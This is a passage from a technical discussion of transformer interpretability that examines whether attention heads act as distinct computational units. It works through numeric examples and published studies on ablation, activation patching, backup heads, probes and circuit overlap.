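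The spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the hidden state changes, and it determines how the evidence from an old token fades. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked this out for one process with three states, which moves from its current state to each of the other two with probability $x$ at every step. The influence of a token from $n$ steps back should then be proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, so with $x = 0.15$ each step back multiplies it by 0.55. A trained transformer with one head had almost exactly this attention pattern, whatever the tokens were.

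If $x$ is above one third, $1-3x$ is negative. At $x = 0.5$, the process never stays in the same state for two steps, so evidence for a state one step ago is evidence against it now, while evidence from two steps ago counts in its favour. Going back one token at a time, the influence of earlier tokens should be −0.5, +0.25, −0.125 and so on. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, and transformers with one head did worse on such data.

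A second head solved the problem. The two heads write in opposite directions, so one adds evidence and the other subtracts it. In the simplest solution, the first head attends to tokens an even number of steps back and the second to tokens an odd number back.

The task constrains only the difference between the two heads' patterns. If both heads moved another 0.1 of their attention from the current token to each of the three tokens before it, the layer's output would stay the same, but both patterns would look less tidy. Piotrowski and colleagues studied one process, so here several heads update one factor. This may also be why the spectrum matters in the study of several factors.

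The same theory suggests that two factors with the same eigenvalue need the same attention pattern, so a single head could update both if it has enough dimensions to write into both subspaces. A second head with the same pattern would only add more dimensions to write into.

### Adding up the heads' attention

Suppose a layer with two heads has to update two factors, F and G. F depends mostly on the latest of three earlier tokens, while G depends on all three more evenly.

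| Attention weights | One token back | Two back | Three back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for F | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Needed for G | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Neither head has the pattern that either factor needs. But if head 1 writes to F's subspace with a strength of 1.5 and head 2 with a strength of −0.5, the total weight on the latest token is 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the weights on the other two tokens are 0.1 each. Swapping the strengths gives exactly the weights for G. A layer with one head per factor would compute the same update, so we can't tell from success at the task which arrangement a model uses.

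*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces a measure called effective subspace attention for such cases. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits send into a given subspace, and recovers each factor's correct update even where the separate attention maps make no sense. In the simple example, where each head only rescales what it writes to a factor's subspace, the measure would be

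$$E_F(t,s) = \sum_h g_{h,F}\,A^h(t,s),$$

where $g_{h,F}$ is the strength with which head $h$ writes to F. Each $A^h$ depends on how the model divides the work, while $E_F$ doesn't.

This measure is useful only if the researcher knows which subspace to examine. The theory specifies the subspaces in the toy task, but in a language model researchers have to find them first, perhaps with a learned dictionary. Kamath and colleagues' formula for the connection between two dictionary features has the same form when summed over heads, though the sum is only as reliable as the features.

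The study shows that shared circuits can arise from ordinary training, even when the model represents the hidden factors separately. It doesn't show how common they are in language models, which have far more heads and more to predict. Sharing may be more limited in language models because many of their heads attend to particular words or to matches between tokens. In the process that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, attention depended almost entirely on distance, and distance-based patterns are easy to build from one another.

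### When does a head earn its status?

The clearest condition for treating a head as a natural unit is that its attention pattern differs from those of the other heads in its layer on the texts in question. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small meet this condition on some texts but not others. After a long match, both attend mostly to the same token, so much of what they write there could be swapped between them with little effect on the output. After a match of one token, only head 5.5 still attends this way. The same swap would then change the prediction, which creates training pressure to keep the heads' contents separate.

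The case for treating a previous-token head as a natural unit is strongest when it is the only one in its layer. "Attends to the previous token" is about as clear as a description of attention can be, but when several heads in a layer do this, as in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the division of content between them is close to arbitrary.

To be a natural unit, a head needs both a distinct attention pattern and an output that makes sense without another head to cancel or complete it. The heads that add and subtract evidence have very different patterns, but each one's purpose is clear only when the two are considered together.

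Having more heads makes sharing less necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the heads will specialise. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) describe a model of training in which heads start out unspecialised and then align with different signals one after another. They note that in practice many heads remain redundant and learn similar representations.

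Jermyn and colleagues designed a penalty that directly encourages a model to use one head per job. For each head, it multiplies the sum of the singular values of $W_{QK}$ by that of $W_{OV}$ and raises the product to a power between ½ and 1, such as ¾. For two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with singular values of 1, the penalty is 4^¾ = 2.8 in one head but only 2 in separate heads. For an induction head that matches along ten directions and copies along ten others, it is 100^¾ = 31.6. Splitting the copying between two heads would raise the total to 37.6, because both would need the full matching circuit. The penalty therefore favours putting unrelated rules in separate heads and keeping induction in one. The team applied it to new attention layers trained to imitate a model's existing ones. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were always somewhat messy, probably because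 of difficulties with training. Ordinary language models aren't trained with this penalty, so their heads can end up with one job each only if the data and the other pressures of training happen to favour it.

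## What does removing or patching a head prove about its role?

Researchers study a head by reading its attention maps, removing it, copying its output from one run into another, or training a classifier to extract information from its output. Each experiment supports a weaker conclusion about the head's role if the head has other roles or shares that role with other heads.

### Where a head attends

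Anthropic's HeadVis tool, described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, includes an "induction score", which is a head's average attention on the pairs of tokens where literal copying would require attention. A high score would be good evidence that a head is an induction head if every head had only one job. If heads can have several, the score can't rule out other jobs, and neither can the random-token test. The score also doesn't measure the head's output.

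An attention map doesn't show whether the model uses a head's output. Kadem and Zheng review earlier experiments in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the prediction. *MURANO* (2026) gives a more recent example from the name task in GPT-2 small. From the last token, the three Name Mover Heads put an average of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.46 of their attention on the right name. But when the researchers replaced all three heads' outputs with averages, the right name's lead over the wrong one rose only from 3.48 to 3.52 logits.

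A head can also matter without an informative attention pattern. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), reports that only ablation revealed the importance of head 30.7.

### Removing one head at a time

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a head. Removing heads one at a time would show which ones a task depends on if every head had a single role that no other head could perform. This test can miss heads that share a behaviour, because one may still produce it when the other is removed.

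Suppose a model has to predict a name, and it succeeds whenever its margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) is positive. Heads A and B each add 2 to the margin, and the rest of the model contributes −1.

| Heads removed | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 | Right |
| A | −1 + 2 = 1 | Right |
| B | −1 + 2 = 1 | Right |
| A and B | −1 | Wrong |

If either of two heads can do the same job without the other, a researcher who removes one head at a time and counts correct answers will see no effect and may conclude that neither head is involved. Only removing both shows that the model depends on them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair takes 10,296 experiments, and testing every group of three takes 487,344.

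The margin is more informative than the count of right answers, because it drops by 2 when either head is missing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends logit differences for this reason. Many parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, and the count misses any part whose removal doesn't change whether the answer is right.

The count also depends on the rest of the model. If the rest contributed −3 instead of −1, the full margin would be 1, and removing either head would make the answer wrong. Each head would then look indispensable, although its own contribution would be the same as before.

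*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a real counterpart to the two-head example in models that process images and text. It studied cases where an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where ablating all 21 changed the prediction, no single-head ablation did. Single ablations still lowered the learned answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7. In PaliGemma 3B, the equivalent share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Single-head tests therefore miss more in some models than in others.

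### When the head has a second job

Suppose head A also helps to close brackets, a task unrelated to names. On bracket prompts, A adds 3 to the margin, B adds nothing and the rest of the model subtracts 1. Removing A lowers the margin from 3 to 1 on name prompts and from 2 to −1 on bracket prompts.

Suppose removing head A hurts performance on two tasks, one involving names and the other brackets. This shows that A matters for both tasks, but not what it does in either. If every head had one job, the result would suggest that the tasks share a step. If A can have two jobs, several explanations fit. A might look for names in one text and for opening brackets in another. It might copy whatever is relevant, which would be a single job. Or it might write the same output whatever the text contains, and later layers might rely on that output in both tasks.

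It can also be hard to show that a head matters for one task in particular. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, removed head 23.12 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The right answer's log-probability fell by 0.26 on arithmetic prompts and by at most 0.09 on any other type, so the head looked specific to arithmetic. But in a larger test that counted exact answers, removing the head spoiled 9.2% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10% of those on another task.

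### Copying activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the "corrupted" prompt is an altered version that doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether the behaviour returns.

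Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose heads A and B write nothing useful in the corrupted run, so the margin there is −1. Restoring either head raises it to 1 and makes the answer right. Denoising therefore finds both heads, while noising finds neither if the researcher only counts right answers. If the rest of the model contributed −3, the results would be reversed, because restoring one head would raise the margin only to −1.

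Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. In an OR gate either part is enough, and in an AND gate both are necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each part contributes its own amount. If the researcher counts right answers, the heads in the two-head example form an OR gate or an AND gate, depending on the rest of the model. If the researcher measures the margin, they form an ADDER gate in both cases.

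Chen and colleagues used noising and denoising to sort the connections between parts of GPT-2 small on the name task. They labelled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same part. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

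The OR connections almost always came from parts with the same function, which suggests redundancy. However, if noising keeps more connections than denoising does, some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND. The proportions of the three types also varied a lot with the search algorithm, so they don't reliably measure how much redundancy the model has.

Patching also has an advantage over removal when a head has several jobs. If the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same opening bracket, head A writes roughly the same thing about brackets in both runs. Copying its output from one run into the other therefore mostly changes what it writes about names, whereas setting the output to zero would remove both. But a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the two prompts ask which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden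 leads. Patching between them finds parts of the model that deal with the person, but not parts that make the model answer with a country.

### How backup heads confuse the results

The eight Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small look fairly unimportant as long as the three Name Movers are working, but they compensate when the Name Movers are removed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced this compensation by ablating whole groups of heads.

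*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) separates two kinds of redundancy. In what philosophers call preemption, a backup head acts only when the main head fails. In overdetermination, both heads are active and either alone would be enough, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Both kinds can look like a behaviour that two heads share.

| Arrangement | Margin with both heads | Without A | Without B | Without both |
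|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A adds 4; B adds 2 only if A is missing | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| A later part adds 4 if either head is active | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

In every row, the model answers correctly until both heads are removed. If the researcher removes only A, even the margin can't distinguish the first two rows. Preemption is a more practical worry than overdetermination. Mueller notes that the effects of several causes in a neural network usually add up, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model.

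Heads that normally have another role can also compensate for a removed head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that both backup heads and negative heads, which normally lower the right name's logit, compensate for missing Name Movers. The backup heads attend more to the right name and raise its logit, while the negative heads attend to it less and so lower its logit less. Wang and colleagues found that one negative head even began to help.

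*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of the compensation for a removed head to layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation step amplifies everything that remains. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

The model in *The Hydra Effect* compensated for missing attention layers even though it was never trained with parts switched off at random. This suggests that compensation can be a side effect of how the model normally works. "Backup" may be the wrong name for the heads in GPT-2 small, because some of them move names on more general text without any ablation. They also move names on the name task if researchers give them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. A head that seems to be a backup on one task can therefore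 do the same work routinely on another.

### Telling redundancy from superposition

To test whether B is a backup, researchers can remove A while holding B's output at its original value. If each head normally adds 2, the margin is 1, as before. If B compensates only when A is removed, holding its output fixed prevents this, and the margin falls to −1.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures the same difference with

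$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the right answer's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Applied to the margin in the example, self-repair is 0 when the heads share the work and 2 when B is a backup.

A result of 0 rules out compensation, but the heads could still be duplicates that each add 2 in the same way. Removing B and doubling A's output would test this. It should restore the original margin on every prompt if the heads are duplicates, but fail on some prompts if they are in superposition, because B then contributes something that A doesn't. For example, the toy heads X and Y together make the model predict 6, but removing Y and doubling X makes it predict 4, because X alone favours 4.

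Doubling would also fail if each head had a separate job, such as one handling gender and the other number. To establish superposition, researchers would still have to show that each head's part makes little sense alone and that both heads also carry parts of other features. Doubling can push activations outside their normal range, so a failure would be more convincing if intermediate strengths failed too.

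*Gotta Catch them all* describes two heads in layer 22 that matter for more than one kind of sycophancy. That alone doesn't show whether the heads are redundant. The researchers also ablated heads in pairs and compared the joint damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone. They concluded that these two heads and a third, in layer 18, can substitute for one another.

### What a probe can read

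A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. For example, it might use one head's output to predict whether a prompt asks for addition or subtraction. If the probe succeeds, the output contains that information. If every head had one job, the probe's success would also be a clue to that job, though the model might not use the information.

A probe is less informative about a head with several roles, because the label it predicts may be unrelated to the role that matters for the task. It can also miss information spread across several heads. In the earlier example with two mixed previous-token heads, the first head wrote the same output for "princess" and "princes", so no probe on that head alone could tell the words apart, though a probe on both heads could.

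Quirke trained probes on the outputs of heads that ablation had identified as important. In Qwen, probes on five such heads together identified the prompt type with 77% to 91% accuracy. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the prompt types at least as well. The information seems to be widely available, so being able to read it from a head is weak evidence that the head has a special role.

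### A head that passed three tests and failed a fourth

Quirke then asked whether a head that passes the usual tests contains an operation that researchers can move to another prompt. The clearest case is head 0.0 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first head in the first layer, on questions about adding and subtracting clock times.

The first test was whether the heads were necessary for answering time questions. Quirke selected five heads whose removal hurt performance on time questions more than on other tasks, and head 0.0 ranked first among them. Removing all five together lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. These figures don't isolate the effect of head 0.0.

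Quirke also counts the head as passing the second test, decodability. But the accuracies reported for Qwen are for sets of five heads, so they don't show how much information head 0.0 contains by itself.

In the third test, Quirke removed the head and then restored its original output at some positions. Restoring it in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it in the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore does its work while the model reads the question. This is weak evidence of what that work is, because restoring the output everywhere would undo the ablation completely, whatever the head did.

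The fourth test was whether the head's output transfers between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks what time it is three hours after five o'clock, and another asks what time it is three hours before five o'clock. If the head's output contains the operation "add", copying it from the first prompt into the second should push the model towards answering eight o'clock.

When Quirke moved the head's output from addition prompts to subtraction prompts, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. In the control, where both prompts asked for the same operation and differed only in other ways, the log-probability rose even more, by 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The patch seems to have carried over general content from the source prompt, with no sign of a specific operation.

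Other heads failed the transfer test too.

| Model | Task | Head | Damage repaired in the prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama | Properties of digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama | Comparing numbers | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama | Comparing numbers | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral | Dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

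The results rule out the common inference that a necessary, readable and repairable head must contain an operation that works in another prompt. They don't show that these heads lack a role. An induction head that copies "sat" has a clear role, even though its output contains the word rather than an instruction to copy. Head 0.0 is also unlikely to contain an operation, because a head in the first layer reads only the tokens themselves.

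These results also don't rule out that the operation is spread over several heads. If it is, moving one head's output would transfer only part of the operation, along with whatever that head contributes to other tasks. Quirke moved all five selected heads together on the time questions, and the source answer rose by 1.328, compared with 1.600 in the control. That makes it less likely that these five heads jointly perform the operation. But Quirke chose them largely by their individual effects, so the set could be missing heads that matter only in combination.

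The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five types of task. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect an operation known to be present. In Qwen, a direction representing a task raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar patch changed the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two hadn't formed a compact representation of the operation. Neither check involved a head in a language model overriding an explicit instruction, so the transfer test may have missed operations that were present.

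### The strongest claim for each kind of evidence

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts researchers tested. The same is true of the other methods, since a head may behave differently on ordinary text. Even if a head has several jobs, the evidence supports the following claims about the tested prompts.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| Attention map | The head attends to these tokens |
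| Removing one head has an effect | The output depends on this head, directly or through later parts |
| Removing one head has no effect | The rest of the model can manage without it, perhaps by compensating |
| Removing a group has an effect | The output depends on at least some of these heads |
| Noising breaks the behaviour | The model needs something in the head's output that differs between the two prompts |
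| Denoising restores the behaviour | The head's clean output is enough, given everything else in the corrupted run |
| Linear probe succeeds | The head's output contains this information |
| Restoring the head repairs the damage | The head's contribution matters at these positions |
| Transfer succeeds and the controls don't | The head's output carries something specific to the operation that also works in another prompt |

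## Do circuits made of heads explain how a model does a task?

Researchers usually study heads to explain how a model does some task, so they combine many ablation and patching results into a circuit. They give every head in the circuit a role, which is a larger claim than any one of those results supports on its own.

### The circuit for Mary and John

Researchers call the name task indirect object identification because the model has to predict the sentence's indirect object. For example, it should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022 was one of the first nearly complete explanations of a behaviour in a language model.

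The researchers worked backwards from the prediction. They first looked for heads whose output directly changes the logits of the two names, and found the Name Mover Heads. To find out what makes these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John", they used path patching, which changes what one part of the model sends to another while leaving its other effects alone. They found the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). They then repeated the step and found heads that detect that "John" occurs twice.

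| Class | Heads | What they do on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record after the first "John" that the token before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use this record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Carry this information to the last token and steer attention away from "John" |
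| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the Name Movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the 26 heads in it still produced 87% of the model's preference for "Mary". The researchers left the MLP layers in place, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

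Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Later methods automate the search by scoring every part or connection and keeping those that matter most, so researchers can now extract dozens of circuits and compare them.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

Some of the 26 heads have other roles. Among the Backup Name Movers, for example, head 10.2 also copies digits and head 9.7 also writes information about pronouns. Removing the name circuit should therefore make the model worse at other tasks too.

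Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits for different tasks overlap in five models with about two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each attention head and each whole MLP block mattered, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit is the set of parts they kept for at least half of its prompts.

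The circuits were consistent across prompts. In the median case, 88.6% of the parts kept for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit. On every task except logic, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks.

But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Only about 4% of the neurons kept for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit.

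Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into parts used by both tasks and parts used by only one. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found in only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception. When the parts unique to its circuit were removed, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

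### How much of the overlap comes from heads?

Much of this lack of specificity comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 parts, and on every task nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so these circuits would overlap heavily even if the method had chosen the blocks at random. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would also probably make it fail at any task. The lack of specificity in this model is therefore weak evidence about its heads.

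Llama-3.2-3B is more informative because its circuits contained roughly 30 to 45 heads per task. Only 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. So few heads served every task, even though the circuits as a whole weren't task-specific.

One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the first token, as many heads do by default. Another, head 15.18, attends to the tokens relevant to each task. From the last token, it puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on "true" and "false" in logic problems and 47% on the names in the name task. Li and Subramani describe these heads as general-purpose, but they didn't test whether the same features drive head 15.18's attention in each task. If the features are the same, the head has one broad job, as the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 probably does, but if they differ, it has several.

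Li and Subramani suggest three explanations for the overlap between circuits:

- MLP blocks may do basic processing that every later computation needs, such as mapping tokens into a useful form.
- Two tasks may use different features that happen to share a head or an MLP block.
- The model may use the same operation for several tasks, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text.

Only the explanation based on different features requires polysemantic parts. Removing whole parts would worsen performance on both tasks under all three explanations, so it can't show which one is correct.

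In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) avoided the problem with MLP blocks by searching only for heads. They looked in Gemma-9B for small sets of heads from which any ten would restore part of the model's ability to separate correct examples from incorrect ones. The three tasks were grammar ("that actress" against "that actresses"), sums such as 1338 + 88 = 1426, and short word problems. They ran the search 20 times and compared the heads it selected most often.

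Grammar and sums shared about 20% of their heads with a loose cutoff and about 9% with a stricter one, and the heads selected most consistently for each task hardly overlapped. On this evidence, the most important heads are fairly specific to one task, and the overlap is mainly among less important ones. But the search selected somewhat different heads each time, so some of the overlap at the loose cutoff may be due to chance.

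Similar tasks can share much more. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the name task with Colored Objects, in which the model must give the colour of one object from a list. In GPT-2 Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. But the tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though heads that copy the answer seemed to play a part in both tasks.

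Such percentages are hard to compare across studies. Many researchers use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across the two circuits. Two sets of ten heads that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, so "half the heads" and "an overlap of 0.33" can describe the same result. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found values of 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs of operations on strings, and 0.36 to 0.42 for the closely related operations of reversing, swapping and shifting.

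A difference in size between two circuits also limits how high the index can be. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares the connections in circuits and reports low but nonzero overlap for most pairs of tasks. Its circuit for subject-verb agreement contains 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and its circuit for Colored Objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only about 0.24.

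Names based on a single task can also mislead. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) identified heads that became active on maths problems after a model had trained on step-by-step reasoning. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing some of these "reasoning heads" lowered the score on a 2024 maths competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question out of 30. Removing a similar number of heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered that score and the scores on three other maths and science tests to zero.

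Removing the reasoning heads from a model with seven billion parameters raised its competition score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The difference is four questions, so chance may account for some of it. The collapse in the smaller model is too large to be explained by chance. Park and colleagues found the trivia heads on trivia tasks, but the model probably needs them for almost any text.

### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

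The search method can create differences between circuits, so these differences don't necessarily mean that the model works differently in the two cases. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two scoring methods produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the method and the task the same and varies only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target, as an induction head would. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band, so they are about equally common in the model's training data.

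The circuits in this study consist of connections, each of which carries the output of one part of the model to a later part. The search tests one connection at a time by replacing what it carries with activations from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the model's predictions barely change. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search on five Pythia models, three times for each of four frequency bands and a mixed vocabulary, which gave 75 circuits.

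The circuits appeared to specialise by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the circuits for the rarest band of words contained 3.2% of all connections, and those for the most common band contained 2.5%. Circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found with more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. This could suggest that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

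To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those found in only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should help mainly in that band. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 in their own band and by 0.733 in the others.

Next, they relaxed the definition of the core to include connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models larger than 70 million parameters, this closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. They also copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the same four models, the prediction followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. They conclude that the circuits differ in structure but compute the same thing, which they call "phantom specialization".

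Redundancy can explain this. Suppose information can travel along connection P or connection Q, either of which is nearly enough alone, and the search deletes any connection whose removal changes the output by less than 0.001. With rare words, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so the search deletes P and then keeps Q. With common words, removing P changes the output by 0.0011, so the search keeps P and later deletes Q. The two circuits differ, although the model uses both connections for both kinds of word.

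Repeating the search within a single band produced similar differences. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run did just as well on another run's test data. A researcher who runs the search once can't tell the stable connections from the interchangeable ones.

The tests can detect specialisation when it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, with the prompt's first token determining which rule applied. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Parts specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

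The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, except that circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger. But similarities between circuits can be misleading, as differences can, and these experiments can't rule out specialisation inside a head. If a polysemantic head used different features for rare and common words, the same connection would carry both, and the circuits would look identical there.

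Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that many evaluations of circuits made of whole heads keep everything a chosen head sends to later layers, including along connections that aren't in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, evaluating the strict core this way raised its accuracy by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a list of heads can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly even if the circuit's explanation of how they interact leaves out most of what matters.

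### Is there one circuit per task?

A circuit for a task usually summarises many prompts, which can hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt of the name task.

The ACC++ method starts from the parts of the model that directly affect the prediction and traces why each head attends to a particular token. It splits the attention score into signals, each consisting of what one earlier part writes along one singular direction of the head's QK matrix. It then removes the signals with the largest effect until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

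In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right answer was the name mentioned first (as in the Mary and John sentence) or second (as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed smaller groups based mainly on the wording of the sentence.

Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, shows how the two groups differ. It copies the right name whether that name comes first or second, but the signals that direct its attention in the two cases point in quite different directions (their cosine similarity is negative). When the second name, "Kelly", is the answer, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, writes the same feature at the last token, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match.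 When the answer is the first name, this matching can't work, and the signals instead reflect more general cues about sentence structure.

Head 9.9 still has one role by the standard used for other heads, since it finds the right name and copies it in both cases. But a diagram showing only which heads take part wouldn't show the difference in how the model identifies the name. Franco and colleagues found something similar in the multilingual model mGPT. It uses many of the same parts for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals between those parts depend on the language.

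This could also be phantom specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the mechanism found on one kind of prompt works on the other. ACC++ also stops listing signals once attention falls below a threshold, so a signal missing from one group's list may still be present at lower strength. However, removing the listed signals often changed how well the model did the task, so at least some of them matter. Researchers could test for phantom specialisation by swapping the signals between sentences with different name orders and checking whether head 9.9 then attends to the wrong name.

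Circuits can also vary between prompts without any change in procedure. Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder features for the name task in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features found on at least half the prompts, but removing each prompt's own most important features lowered the right name's log-probability by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

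Some variation is unavoidable here because a feature for "Mary" is useful only in sentences about Mary, but the procedure could still be the same for every name. The split by name order in GPT-2 small is better evidence of a difference in procedure because it doesn't depend on which names appear.

### When a pruned circuit beats the model

When researchers remove everything in a model except a circuit, the circuit can score well on the task because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. A good score is therefore not enough to show that the circuit explains how the full model does the task.

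Suppose the Name Movers add 5 to the right name's lead over the wrong one and the Negative Name Movers subtract 2, so the full model's lead is 3. A circuit that leaves out the negative heads is smaller and scores higher, with a lead of 5. If researchers prefer small circuits with high scores, they will choose this one, even though it is a less accurate explanation of the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that circuits pruned without worst-case ablations can look simpler than the model's real computation and even outperform it. In the example, a worst-case test would include restoring the negative heads. The lead would then drop from 5 to 3, which would show that these heads affect the output and belong in the explanation.

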